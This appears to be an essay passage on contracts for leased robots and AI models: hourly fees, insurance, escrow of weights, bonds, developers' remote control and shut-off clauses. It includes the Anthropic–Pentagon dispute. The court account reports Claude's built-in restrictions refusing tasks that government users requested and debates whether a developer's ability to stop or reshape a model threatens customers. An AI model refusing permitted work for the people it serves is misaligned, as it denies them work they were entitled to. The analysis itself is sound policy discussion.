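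In 1962 Bristol Siddeley, a British engine maker that Rolls-Royce acquired four years later, began offering Power-by-the-Hour, a complete replacement service for its Viper engine at a fixed price per flying hour. According to Rolls-Royce (2012), operators paid only for engines that performed well. Serguei Netessine, who studies such contracts, described the airline's side to Knowledge at Wharton: "I am buying a working airplane, and when it works, I pay you." Under the traditional arrangement, an airline pays for the labour and parts in each repair, so a breakdown often brings the engine's maker more work. Under an hourly contract, the maker earns nothing while the engine is grounded and has to pay for the repair.

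Rolls-Royce has an incentive to look after its engines even when it doesn't own them. *Contracts for Advanced Services* (West, Alves and colleagues, 2022) explains that a finance company normally owns both the aircraft and its engines and leases them to the airline for a daily fee. The finance company requires the airline to have a competent firm maintain the engines. Rolls-Royce's incentive therefore comes from how the airline pays it. An AI customer could give a developer a similar incentive to maintain a model without changing who owns the weights.

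### What the engine records show

Guajardo, Cohen, Netessine and colleagues (2012), in *Impact of Performance-Based Contracting on Product Reliability*, tested whether hourly payment makes engines more reliable. Rolls-Royce gave them records from July 2002 to July 2007 for 763 engines belonging to 62 customers. About 79 per cent of the engines were on hourly contracts, and customers paid for each repair on the rest. The researchers measured reliability by the average number of flying hours between removals of an engine from the aircraft for repair or maintenance.

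In a 2009 working version of the study, engines on hourly contracts did slightly worse, averaging 3,369 hours between removals compared with 3,712 for the others. Hourly payment may not have caused the difference, because customers choose their own contracts, and an airline that expects a lot of engine trouble has more reason to want one that covers every repair.

To correct for this, the researchers first estimated how a customer's fleet size and engine model affected its choice of contract. They then estimated the contract's effect on reliability, allowing for the engine's age and model and for hidden traits of the customer that might affect both its choice of contract and its engines. With this correction, hourly payment added about 790 flying hours between removals. The estimated improvement was 10 to 25 per cent in the working version and 25 to 40 per cent in the version published in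 2012. The published results are consistent with more frequent scheduled maintenance and with more careful work on each visit.

The 790-hour estimate is uncertain. On the researchers' most cautious calculation, its 90 per cent confidence interval runs from 32 to 1,548 hours. When they used the same calculation for three other measures of reliability, the effect was no longer statistically significant. The correction assumes that the hidden traits are unrelated to fleet size, which is debatable because a large airline may have better mechanics. The records cover one manufacturer, leave out engines that nobody removed in those five years, and don't follow any engine from one kind of contract to the other. Rolls-Royce paid for part of the research.

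The study's main limitation for robots and AI is that it compared hourly payment with payment per repair and didn't test a flat fee, under which a supplier gains nothing from extra repairs. *Performance Contracting in After-Sales Service Supply Chains* (Kim, Cohen and Netessine, 2007) uses a mathematical model to compare fixed prices, repayment of costs and payment for performance. When the companies in the model disliked risk, the best contract mixed all three.

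### One robot under two fees

Robot providers use both kinds of fee. Industry Today describes charges per operating hour or per item handled. *To service, or not to service* (Nigel Smith, 2020) describes leases in which the customer pays a monthly, quarterly or yearly fee and the provider pays for repairs. Smith runs a company that sells industrial robots.

Suppose a customer wants a robot to work 500 hours a month and can pay either $3,000 a month or $6 an hour. Without preventive maintenance, the robot loses 60 of those hours to breakdowns. If the provider spends $200 a month on maintenance, the robot loses only 10 hours, and the provider's repair bill falls from $250 to $100.

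| Each month | Flat fee, no maintenance | Flat fee, maintenance | Hourly fee, no maintenance | Hourly fee, maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours worked | 440 | 490 | 440 | 490 |
| Fee | $3,000 | $3,000 | $2,640 | $2,940 |
| Preventive maintenance | $0 | $200 | $0 | $200 |
| Repairs | $250 | $100 | $250 | $100 |
| Left for the provider | $2,750 | $2,700 | $2,390 | $2,640 |

Under the flat fee, the provider earns $50 more a month by skipping maintenance, while the customer loses 50 hours of work. Under the hourly fee, skipping maintenance costs the provider $250 a month.

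A provider on a flat fee still has some reasons to look after the robot, because it wants the customer to renew and will own the machine when the contract ends. If neglect would cut the robot's resale value by $3,600 over a three-year contract, or $100 a month, maintenance leaves the provider $50 a month better off even under the flat fee. In this case, ownership encourages upkeep, though less than the hourly fee does.

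Under hourly payment, the provider earns less in months when the customer has little work for the robot. Rolls-Royce limits this risk by requiring customers to guarantee a minimum number of flying hours each quarter. But if the robot customer guaranteed payment for 450 hours a month, even when breakdowns caused the shortfall, a provider that skipped maintenance would collect $2,700 instead of $2,640, and would lose only $190 through its neglect instead of $250. The contract should therefore subtract breakdown time from the minimum.

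An hourly fee also gives the provider a reason to keep running a robot that may be unsafe. A six-hour safety inspection costs the provider $36 in lost fees, plus the technician's time. The customer could agree to pay for those hours as if the robot had worked.

### Why these incentives are weaker for AI

The owner of a robot that wears out early has to pay for a new one, whereas another copy of an AI model costs almost nothing and a used copy has no resale value. An AI developer on a flat fee therefore lacks the $100-a-month incentive that led the robot's owner to maintain the robot. Keeping title to the weights gives the developer a reason to protect them from copying, but little financial reason to repair them.

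However, repairing a model can be much cheaper than repairing robots. If a developer spends $500,000 correcting a fault in a model with 10,000 customers, the cost is $50 per customer. A robot provider with 10,000 faulty joints would need 10,000 new joints and people to fit them. The advantage disappears when a model has few customers, so old or specially trained versions are the most likely to go without repairs.

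Payment per request resembles an hourly fee because the developer earns nothing while the model is offline. This gives the developer a strong incentive to keep the service available but a weaker one to make the answers right. A robot provider paid by the item earns nothing for a bin its robot drops, whereas an AI developer usually charges for a wrong answer and again when the customer repeats the question. The developer and customer could agree on a price per completed task, but only if the customer can tell whether the model has completed it.

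Harm to people outside the contract doesn't reduce the developer's fees either. Suppose a model brings in $2 million a day and costs $1.2 million a day to run. Taking it offline for three days to repair a dangerous fault would lose the developer $2.4 million in profit. If leaving it online for those days would cost the people it injures $5 million, the developer should clearly take it offline. But those people don't pay for the model, so their losses affect the developer only if they sue, a regulator acts or customers leave because of the harm.

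Dangerous failures are also too rare to measure the way the engine study measured removals. A triage model might contribute to one death in several years, so payment based on quarterly results would reward a careless developer in almost every quarter. Kim, Cohen and Netessine (2010) describe a related problem with paying for uptime when breakdowns are rare. The supplier has to keep people and equipment ready to recover from a breakdown, even though they sit idle most of the time. A hospital that wants someone on call at night should probably pay for that directly and test it with an unannounced phone call.

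Developers usually know more than their customers about a new model's weaknesses. A developer may agree to payment by results because it is confident in its model, or because it expects failures to go unnoticed. Bakshi, Kim and Savva (2015), in *Signaling New Product Reliability with After-Sales Service Contracts*, examine whether payment by results keeps its advantages when only the vendor knows how reliable a new product is. A hospital buying a triage model could learn more about its reliability by running its own Acceptance Test before agreeing on a price.

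### Credits, held-back fees and insurance

A service credit gives back part of the developer's fee when it misses a target. If the hospital pays $50,000 a month and the credit is 10 per cent, it gets $5,000 back after a month with too many outages, which might not cover the cost of the extra nurses it needed. Credits work well for faults that happen often and are easy to time, but they work badly for safety, so clause 7 of the sample contract exempts safety stops.

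The hospital could instead hold back 10 per cent of each payment, which comes to $15,000 a quarter, and release it when the developer has met agreed safety targets. The targets should cover the developer's work, such as monthly tests, repairs within the deadline and practice shutdowns, because a target for a low number of incidents would reward the developer for not looking for them. An independent tester should decide whether the developer has met the targets, because the hospital saves money if the developer misses them.

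No one will start a $500,000 repair over $15,000. But if all 15 hospitals that use the triage model had the same clause, together they would withhold $225,000 each quarter, which might be enough to prompt the repair.

Insurance can turn a rare injury into a regular cost. If a model has a 1 in 200 chance each year of causing a $4 million claim, the average loss is $20,000 a year, and an insurer might charge $30,000 to cover it. If better testing halves the chance, the premium could fall to $15,000, saving the developer $15,000 every year, including the years when nothing goes wrong. This works only if the developer pays the premium and the insurer can tell good testing from bad. The developer should also pay the first part of any claim, so that being insured doesn't make it careless.

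A few insurers began offering something like this in 2025. In April, the Canadian start-up Armilla launched a policy with Lloyd's of London underwriters that covers claims arising when an AI tool underperforms. Armilla assesses the tool first and bases the cover on how far its performance later drops. A fall in a chatbot's accuracy from 95 to 85 per cent might therefore be covered, but a fault present from the start might not. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up that launched in July, combines insurance for AI agents with a safety standard and audits.

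Other insurers moved to limit their exposure. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI claims from some policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wordings for American insurers, produced optional generative AI exclusions that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026. A company that leases a robot controlled by a generative model could buy the liability cover its lease requires and find that the policy excludes accidents caused by the model.

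Insurers worry most about many claims arriving together. An executive at Aon, an insurance broker, told the Financial Times that the industry could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company, but not thousands of losses at once from one developer's mistake. Leased robots usually break down one at a time, but a fault in an AI model is present in every copy. An insurer could limit its total payout for any one fault across all customers, but other claimants might then use up the cover before the hospital is paid.

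### The closure of Embodied

Embodied made Moxie, a robot companion for children aged five to ten. Families bought the robot outright, but it needed Embodied's servers to hold a conversation. In December 2024 the company announced that it was closing and that every Moxie would probably stop working within days. It offered no refunds for the robot, which had sold for $799, according to Axios' *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (2024).

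Embodied's *Closing FAQs* blamed the company's closure on an investor who withdrew at the last minute. All warranties and repairs would end with the company. Customers who had borrowed to buy a Moxie robot would have to discuss their remaining payments with the lender. Embodied called the announcement a courtesy because its terms allowed it to end the service at any time without notice. It promised to delete the data Moxie had collected from families, but if someone bought the company, the new owner would get the data and decide how to use it.

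The notice also told owners that Moxie couldn't run without the company's cloud service. Within weeks, a group of former Embodied engineers had produced OpenMoxie, a program that lets owners run a substitute server at home. Embodied's *OpenMoxie Release* told owners to install a final update before the official servers closed, no later than 30 January 2025. Owners who missed the deadline had a robot that could no longer connect to any server. Embodied offered no support, accepted no liability, and referred people who needed help to a Reddit discussion and a TikTok video. OpenMoxie still used OpenAI's models for open conversation, so owners continued to depend on a company that had promised them nothing about Moxie.

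Owning their robots did the families little good because Embodied controlled the servers. Leasing would have helped only if the contract had provided for someone else to run them. A lease could even have left the families worse off, because if a robot provider goes bankrupt, its creditors may sell the leased machines, while customers who bought their robots keep the hardware.

In the newsletter article *What Happens When Robots Die?*, Aaron argues that Embodied should have placed its software with a trusted third party from the start. Schools and clinics could then have kept their robots running without waiting for volunteers. That seems right for a school with its own technicians, but most families would still have needed a company to run the server and someone to pay for it.

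### The sale of Character.AI

Character.AI, the chatbot company in the *Garcia* case, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Investors had once valued it at more than $1 billion. Bankruptcy documents showed that it wasn't earning enough to cover the cost of running its platform, according to Harrison Dupré (2026). It filed under Chapter 11, which lets a business keep operating under court supervision while it deals with its debts, so users did not lose the service overnight, as Moxie's owners had feared they would lose theirs.

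Character.AI put nearly everything up for sale, including its models, and held an auction on 1 December. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a newly formed company, won the app, the brand and the models with a bid of more than $32 million, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). About $24.7 million of that was cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a permanent licence to some of the technology and for certain legal claims. The court was due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December, and Character.AI expected to complete them around the end of the month. It also named a backup bidder in case the first sale fell through.

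The buyer may not take on the old company's responsibilities. Character.AI's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) offers the assets "free and clear" of claims as far as the law allows. Someone harmed by a chatbot before the sale would generally have to claim against what is left of the old company, alongside its other creditors. The notice also separates the assets from the company's contracts. Under American bankruptcy law, a company can transfer the contracts a buyer wants and abandon others. Customers whose contracts are abandoned can claim money from the old company, but it may never pay them in full.

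*Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a draft contract for the sale offered the assets as is, with all faults. The buyer has said publicly that it will maintain high safety standards, but that is much weaker than a duty to repair a model within 30 days.

The argument over the sale has mostly concerned users' private chats. State attorneys general counted more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million belonging to minors, according to Harrison Dupré's *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (2026). Thirty-nine states and the District of Columbia proposed nine conditions for handling the data, and the draft contract that Rijo examined included none of them. The states and the Justice Department's bankruptcy supervisor also asked for an independent privacy ombudsman. On 30 October the judge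 encouraged the company to consider one but didn't require it, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). The judge later made the company reveal that an investment firm called Octave Advisors was behind Smirks and Pangs.

Under the terms announced in December, the buyer gets adult users' accounts and chat histories but no accounts or data belonging to under-18s. Character.AI says this is necessary to keep the service running without interruption. It has a point, since many users would want their old conversations. But the accounts are probably also much of why the buyer wanted the business, so users may have to give up some privacy to keep the service running. A hospital's contract should rule out this trade-off by forbidding any transfer of patient data without the hospital's consent, even if that makes the developer harder to sell.

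Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, wanted the court to pause the sale of the models as well, until the court knew whether the company had trained them on data it had no right to use. If the company had, a new owner might later have to stop using a model that its customers relied on.

### Escrow of weights and code

Under an escrow agreement, the developer gives an independent custodian what someone else would need to run the system, and the custodian releases it if certain events occur. The deposit for ordinary software is mainly source code and instructions, but for an AI system it should also include the weights, filters, settings and tests, and a description of the computers needed. A robot's deposit also needs the cryptographic keys that let a new company install updates. Without them, a successor to Boston Dynamics could have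 all of Spot's software but be unable to change it on any robot.

Locks on customer-held copies create the same problem. If a hospital's model needs a new key every 90 days and the developer closes, the model will stop within 90 days, even if it is working well. The custodian therefore also needs to be able to issue keys.

The deposited files may be out of date or incomplete, and unless someone tests them, nobody will find out until an emergency. Once a year, an engineer who doesn't work for the developer should build a working system from the deposit alone and run the Acceptance Test on it. This is tedious and costs money, but without it the deposit may be worthless.

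American courts often won't enforce a clause that takes rights away from a company merely because it has filed for bankruptcy, so a missed repair or an unanswered emergency call is a safer trigger for the release. If the bankrupt developer abandons the contract, section 365(n) of the Bankruptcy Code lets a customer with a licence to intellectual property keep using what it licensed, including material in escrow, for the rest of the term. The customer can't make the developer keep repairing the system. This protection probably covers a copy the customer holds, but a customer with hosted access may not have the right kind of licence.

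A customer that keeps its licence in this way must keep paying the full licence fee and gives up the right to deduct its losses. If the contract sets a single price for the licence and upkeep, the customer could end up paying for repairs it never receives. The contract should therefore price them separately, and the hospital should hold back fees only from the upkeep price.

### A successor's right to step in

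West and colleagues warn that a customer whose service provider fails may have to relearn skills it had outsourced. A hospital is unlikely to learn how to retrain a language model in a week, so it could name a successor in advance, a company with the right to take over and run the system. The successor would need permission to use the weights, access to the computers and patient data, and ideally a few of the developer's former staff. For robots, it would also need spare parts and technicians near the customer's site.

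The following clause would extend the hospital's sample contract.

> Clause 9. Within five days of releasing a version, the Developer shall deposit with the Custodian every item in Schedule 1 that it controls and all keys needed to run and update the System. If the Developer misses a deadline in Clause 2 by seven days, or its duty officer cannot be reached for 48 hours, the Custodian shall release the deposit to the Successor. The Successor may use the deposit only to maintain, repair or withdraw the System for existing customers. If nobody has taken over these duties within 60 days of the deposit's release, the Customer shall stop using the System.

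The last sentence is there because a copy that nobody maintains will accumulate security flaws, and no developer will warn the hospital about faults discovered elsewhere. It may seem harsh, since the model might still be working well, but sixty days gives the hospital time to find another model or return to its paper protocol.

### How large a bond should be

A successor that takes over the upkeep will need to be paid, and a bond can provide the money. A bond is a promise by a bank or insurer to pay a fixed sum if the developer fails to do what it agreed. Because the bank or insurer pays, the money should still be available when the developer has none.

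The amount of financial security needed depends on the cost of keeping the system safe until customers can move to another. Suppose 15 hospitals run the triage model on their own computers, and each pays $8,000 a month for upkeep, separately from the licence. The successor spends $180,000 taking over. After that, its staff and test computers cost $160,000 a month, whether it serves one hospital or 15. The hospitals need a year to find another model, and moving costs each of them $60,000.

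| Cost | All 15 hospitals | One hospital alone |
|---|---|---|
| Taking over the system | $180,000 | $180,000 |
| Staff and computers for 12 months | $1,920,000 | $1,920,000 |
| Less upkeep fees now paid to the successor | −$1,440,000 | −$96,000 |
| Moving to another model | $900,000 | $60,000 |
| **Size of the bond** | **$1,560,000** | **$2,064,000** |

If a bank charges 2 per cent of the bond a year, the shared bond costs $31,200, or $2,080 per hospital. A hospital with its own bond would pay $41,280, nearly 20 times as much. Hospitals that use the same model should therefore ask for a shared bond and the same successor.

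The calculation assumes the hospitals pay monthly. If they had all paid for a year's upkeep in advance and the developer had spent the money, they would have no fees to redirect, and the shared bond would have to be $3 million. Customers of a company that might fail should avoid paying far ahead, even for a discount.

A bank may refuse to back a financially weak developer, or demand so much security that the developer can't afford the bond. That is frustrating for a small company with a good model, but the hospital learns of the risk before it signs. The bond in this example pays only for upkeep, so a patient injured by the model would need to claim on liability insurance.

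### Protecting the extra copy

Every escrow deposit creates another copy of the weights for someone to steal. A custodian that holds models from several developers would be an especially attractive target, and an escrow firm used to storing source code may not be prepared to protect weights worth many millions of dollars. The developer can encrypt the deposit and give the key to a second custodian, so a thief would have to break into both. The first custodian should keep the file on a machine with no network connection. These precautions slow release, perhaps by a day, which the hospital can manage if it has practised working without the model.

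The leading developers are unlikely to deposit their best weights for one hospital, and security is a good reason to refuse. A customer that uses a model through another company's cloud could ask instead for the cloud company to have the right to keep serving it if the developer fails, which would be easier to grant. If Amazon could keep serving Claude on Bedrock for a year if Anthropic failed, customers would have time to move and nobody would need to make another copy of the weights. But Amazon might not be able to repair a dangerous fault in the weights, so it would also need a duty to switch the model off if one appeared.

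## Why customers object to a supplier that keeps control

Many duties in the sample contract depend on the developer being able to change or stop a model that its customers rely on. A hospital will welcome that power when the model gives dangerous advice, but it may object if the developer can also use it in a dispute over an unpaid invoice or what the model is for.

### Cars that stop after a missed payment

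Lenders used to have to send someone to repossess a car. This was expensive, so they usually waited until the driver had missed at least two monthly payments. Some American states also required notice, or let the driver catch up on the debt and keep the car. *The Internet of Torts* (Crootof, 2019) describes how lenders began using devices that stop a car from starting, which let them disable it remotely within days of a missed payment. Some parents reportedly couldn't take their children to the emergency room, and some cars stopped while idling at an intersection.

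Crootof uses the term "remote interference" for a company using its connection to a device to alter it or turn it off. Her article is about products for personal and household use, such as cars, fire alarms and pacemakers. She was concerned with devices that carry out the company's commands exactly, whereas other scholars had written about hackers and malfunctions.

She argued that contract law and tort law (the law of compensation for harm) together protected the companies. Suppose a lender disables a father's car, and his daughter's illness gets worse because he can't drive her to hospital. His contract probably limits the lender's liability. The law's implied promise that goods are fit for use is hard to apply to a product bundled with a service. If he claims that the lender interfered with his property, the lender can reply that the contract warned him it might disable the car. He would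 also struggle to show that the lender had a duty to keep the car running, or that the shut-off caused the harm, because his daughter was already ill.

Crootof wanted courts to stop enforcing some clauses that limit companies' liability and to hold companies responsible for more of the consequences of a shut-off. She also proposed an implied warranty of "reasonable interference", under which a company would in effect promise to use its remote access with care. Under her proposals, a harmful shut-off could also count as a product defect, and companies might owe their customers some of the loyalty that a trustee owes.

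She accepted that remote access has benefits. In 2018 Tesla shortened the braking distance of its Model 3 by nineteen feet with a software update. Remote disabling also avoids confrontations between drivers and repossession agents, and may make lenders more willing to lend to people with poor credit. Her proposals would let companies keep their access but make them pay when they misuse it.

The same approach would suit AI, but a developer that suspects a dangerous fault could face claims from patients if it leaves the model running and from hospitals if it stops the model needlessly. A fair rule would judge the developer on what it knew when it decided. Businesses can't rely on courts to override terms they agreed to, so a hospital should write its protection into the contract.

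### One repairer, exposed data and a changed system

When only one company can repair a system, the customer has little protection against that company's prices. Only Boston Dynamics and its approved affiliates may repair a leased Spot, and normally only the developer can retrain a hosted model. In the earlier bond example, each hospital paid $8,000 a month for upkeep, and moving to another model cost $60,000. If a hospital needed a model for one more year and a rival charged the same $8,000, the developer could raise its price by almost $5,000 a month and staying would still be cheaper than moving.

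Having a single repairer makes sense because another company's repairs might introduce new faults, and after an accident the two companies would blame each other. Capping repair prices does not reduce safety as long as the cap covers the real cost of the work.

Customers also worry about what the supplier can see. A warehouse's robot logs could reveal how many orders it ships and when it is short of staff, which would interest a supplier that also serves the warehouse's competitors. Sending counts instead of full records, as in clause 3, protects most of those secrets but weakens monitoring somewhat.

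A third objection is that the supplier can change a system after the customer has tested it. A hospital that has tested one version of a model knows little about the next one, and United Robotics Group's conditions let the company change a robot without the customer's consent. But a customer that refuses all changes is left with faults that an update might have fixed. The American military and Anthropic spent much of 2026 in court over a version of this problem.

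### The Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses"

Anthropic began working with the Pentagon in 2024. According to the company's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), the Pentagon used special versions of Claude under terms that banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, among other things. It granted Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in 2025 the two signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic says the Pentagon first objected to the restrictions in September 2025, when it asked to use Claude for "all lawful uses".

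Anthropic offered to relax its other restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. It said Claude wasn't safe enough for autonomous weapons because an error could kill American troops or civilians. It also thought surveillance law hadn't kept up with what AI can do with enormous amounts of personal information.

The department worried about depending on a supplier that might object in the middle of an operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes an episode the department cited, in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that this raised doubts about whether the company would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. Media reports linked the episode to the operation of 3 January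 2026 that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him until 27 February to accept the new term. Anthropic says Hegseth threatened either to label the company a supply chain risk or to take over Claude under the Defense Production Act. The company refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology.

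Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March. On 6 March the department ordered its staff and contractors to remove Anthropic's products from its systems within 180 days. Negotiations had continued, and on 4 March, the day Anthropic received notice of the designation, Michael emailed Amodei to say "I think we are very close here".

Anthropic argued that nobody would negotiate with a suspected saboteur or keep using its product for six months. This is a good argument against any claim of an emergency, but it is weaker against the claim of a long-term risk, because a customer may need months to stop using a supplier it no longer trusts.

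### No kill switch on a classified network

In a brief filed on 22 April with the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, Anthropic said it had "no back door or remote kill switch" for copies of Claude on the department's secure networks. It said its staff couldn't log in to change or disable a running model, and it couldn't see how the military used one. Anthropic described a deployed model as "static", meaning the model didn't change by itself and Anthropic couldn't secretly alter it. Any Anthropic engineer working on a deployed copy would get access from the department and be supervised by it.

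The company accepted that it could influence a model before deployment, but said the government tested and approved every model first. It had also offered contract language giving up any veto over military operations.

Michael disputed part of this in a declaration to the court, listing ways he thought Anthropic could still affect its models after delivery. But for the isolated networks Anthropic described, its account fits what is generally true when a customer holds a copy of a model without special locks.

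The same facts would worry a customer that wanted the developer to keep it safe. If Anthropic had found a fault that made Claude misidentify hospitals as military targets, it could only have warned the department, offered a new version and waited. Anthropic's best defence against the charge that it had too much control was therefore evidence that it couldn't withdraw Claude by itself.

### Two courts and two statutes

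At the hearing on 19 May, two of the three judges seemed more interested in how little anyone can know about a model. Judge Neomi Rao said, "This is a fundamental black box," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Judge Gregory Katsas said the model might not work as the government wanted.

The D.C. Circuit ruled 2-1 against Anthropic on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The case depended on a 2018 law about the security of government technology, which defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design, operation or maintenance, among other things, so as to "deny" or "disrupt" its function. Anthropic argued that the definition covered only hidden and hostile acts. It pointed out that Congress had been thinking of companies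 such as Kaspersky, a Russian software firm, and Huawei, a Chinese equipment maker.

The majority accepted that Anthropic had noble intentions, but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude, and those restrictions had more than once stopped the model from doing tasks government users requested. Amodei had told the department that he knew of no case where the usage restrictions had obstructed a military operation. Both could be true, since a model can refuse a task without obstructing an operation.

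On the kill switch, the majority answered that Anthropic reshapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version. The department could avoid this only by keeping its old version, but it could not use AI systems "trapped in amber". The majority also let Hegseth break completely with Anthropic without first examining every possible use of Claude by every contractor.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She noted that "manipulate" appears in the law beside words such as "sabotage", and concluded that it covers only subversive and deceptive acts, not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government disliked. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

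The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California had already ruled for Anthropic on 27 August, setting aside a separate designation that Hegseth had made under another law with a narrower definition of supply chain risk. Its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) described the government's record as "slim". The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions under that narrower definition.

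The difference between the statutes doesn't explain everything. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the California judge found the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech about AI safety. The D.C. Circuit found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. The California case also covered the President's order to all federal agencies and a ban on defence contractors doing any business with Anthropic, which may have strengthened the evidence of retaliation.

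In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026), who had supported the government in the D.C. Circuit, criticised the California judge for giving too little weight to the uncertainty a customer faces when a vital supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses". Many civilian customers would sympathise. But that uncertainty is normally a reason to choose another supplier, which Anthropic agreed the department was free to do. The designation went further by barring contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

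On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The September ruling stands in the meantime. Frazier criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind (*Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, 2026). On 20 November Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Three cases are thin evidence, though, and appeals courts grant few such requests.

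If the majority's reading survives, it could conflict with the withdrawal duties in the sample contract. A developer that stops a dangerous model denies the customer the model's function, and the reading makes no exception for good motives. This law wouldn't normally cover a hospital's private contract, but a developer selling to an American agency should get the agency's written agreement to any shut-off clause.

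### Three kinds of influence

The two sides often argued about different things. Anthropic's statement about the kill switch concerned access to a running copy. The majority was worried about Anthropic shaping the next version, and the dispute had begun over contractual limits on use. The table compares Anthropic's position on the classified networks with that of the two robot companies.

| Influence | Anthropic on classified networks | Companies that lease out robots |
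|---|---|---|
| Reaching into a running copy | None without the department's help, according to Anthropic | Boston Dynamics needs the customer's consent to log in. United Robotics Group may update a robot without consent |
| Shaping the next version | Yes, through training, but the department can test a version and reject it | Yes. Only Boston Dynamics can write Spot's operating software, though the customer chooses when to install it |
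| Restricting use by contract | Yes, but Anthropic can't see whether the department complies | Yes. Both leases limit how the customer may use the robot |

A robot lessor can have all three, and it can also sue to recover the machine or collect it from the customer's site. The Spot lease bans weapons, and Anthropic's terms similarly banned one use of them. A military customer could therefore make much the same complaint about Boston Dynamics, especially if the customer needed new software that only Boston Dynamics could sign.

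Training can connect the other two kinds of influence. If a developer's contract bans a use and its model is trained to refuse it, the model enforces the ban even on a network the developer can't reach. This is probably the strongest point in the majority's favour, because a customer in an emergency can ignore a contract term and argue about it afterwards, whereas a refusal takes effect immediately.

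Testing reduces the risk but does not remove it. Suppose a new version wrongly refuses one task in a thousand. If the customer tries 500 tasks chosen at random from its normal work, it has a 61 per cent chance of seeing no refusals. With 3,000 tasks, the chance falls to 5 per cent. The sample may not include rare tasks that matter only in wartime or during an epidemic, so the customer should test those deliberately.

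The majority's argument about the next version also applies to every developer, because all of them shape their models through training and no customer can read a model's intentions from its weights. The argument is a good reason for a customer to test each version and have a second supplier, but it doesn't help the customer decide which developer is dangerous. The department did find alternatives. Its chief technology officer said in September that it had moved about 90 per cent of its classified AI work away from Anthropic, according to Constantin. A hospital with two technicians would find switching much harder.

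### Terms that limit a supplier's control

The contract can let the developer stop a dangerous model but limit when it may do so. Each limit has a drawback, which the earlier example of 15 hospitals can help to measure. Each hospital's triage model assesses ten patients an hour, so together the models assess 150 an hour.

Advance notice suits changes that can wait, such as a new usage rule or the retirement of a version. Thirty days would let a hospital object, retrain its nurses or look for another supplier. But requiring notice is dangerous in an emergency. If the developer had to give 24 hours' warning before stopping a faulty model, the model would assess another 3,600 patients in that time.

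**Testing before an update** answers the objection about changes to a system the customer has approved. Clause 5 already gives the hospital seven days to run a routine update alongside its current version. Suppose the update would cut the share of urgent patients the model misses from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The 15 hospitals together see 300 urgent patients a day, so a week's delay would mean ten or eleven extra misses. The delay seems justified, because an untested update could be worse than the old version by a much larger margin.

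A contract clause that limits shut-offs to emergencies prevents the developer from using them to collect debts or win disputes. The clause should also cover refusing to renew an expiring key, which has the same effect. The developer can still sue for its fees.

The limit is a bigger problem when the dispute is about a forbidden use, because that use may continue until someone settles the dispute. A military operation could be over by then. The contract can list a few uses so harmful that they justify an immediate stop, but the customer must agree to the list before signing. The Pentagon and Anthropic couldn't agree on a list of two such uses, and changing the contract's wording wouldn't have resolved their disagreement.

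A presidential memo in June went further in the customer's favour. It required suppliers to get the government's approval before disabling, degrading or modifying a model that American forces depend on. There is a case for this in combat, where a sudden stop could kill soldiers. But if a developer reports a dangerous fault and the government takes two days to approve a shut-off, the government should be responsible for any harm the fault causes in those two days.

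**Independent review** lets the customer challenge a shut-off but not overrule it. The review should come after the shut-off, because if a reviewer took six hours to approve it in advance, the faulty model would assess 900 more patients. A mistaken shut-off could last for the whole review, so the reviewer needs a short deadline. The customer and supplier should choose the reviewer when they sign the contract, because the reviewer will need access to confidential records, which could require a security clearance on a military network.

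> Clause 10. The Developer may stop or restrict the System without notice only if Clause 7 or the law requires it, or to prevent a use listed in Schedule 4. Refusing to renew a key counts as a stop. The Developer shall give 30 days' written notice, with reasons, of any other restriction. After a stop, the Customer may ask the Reviewer to decide within three days whether the Developer had reasonable grounds. The stop remains in force until the Reviewer decides. If the Developer had no reasonable grounds, it shall confirm at once that the System may return to use, and shall pay the Customer's cost of working without it.

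The developer meets the test if it had reasonable grounds, even if it turns out to have been wrong. Like clause 7's exemption from uptime promises, this avoids penalising a developer for a cautious stop.

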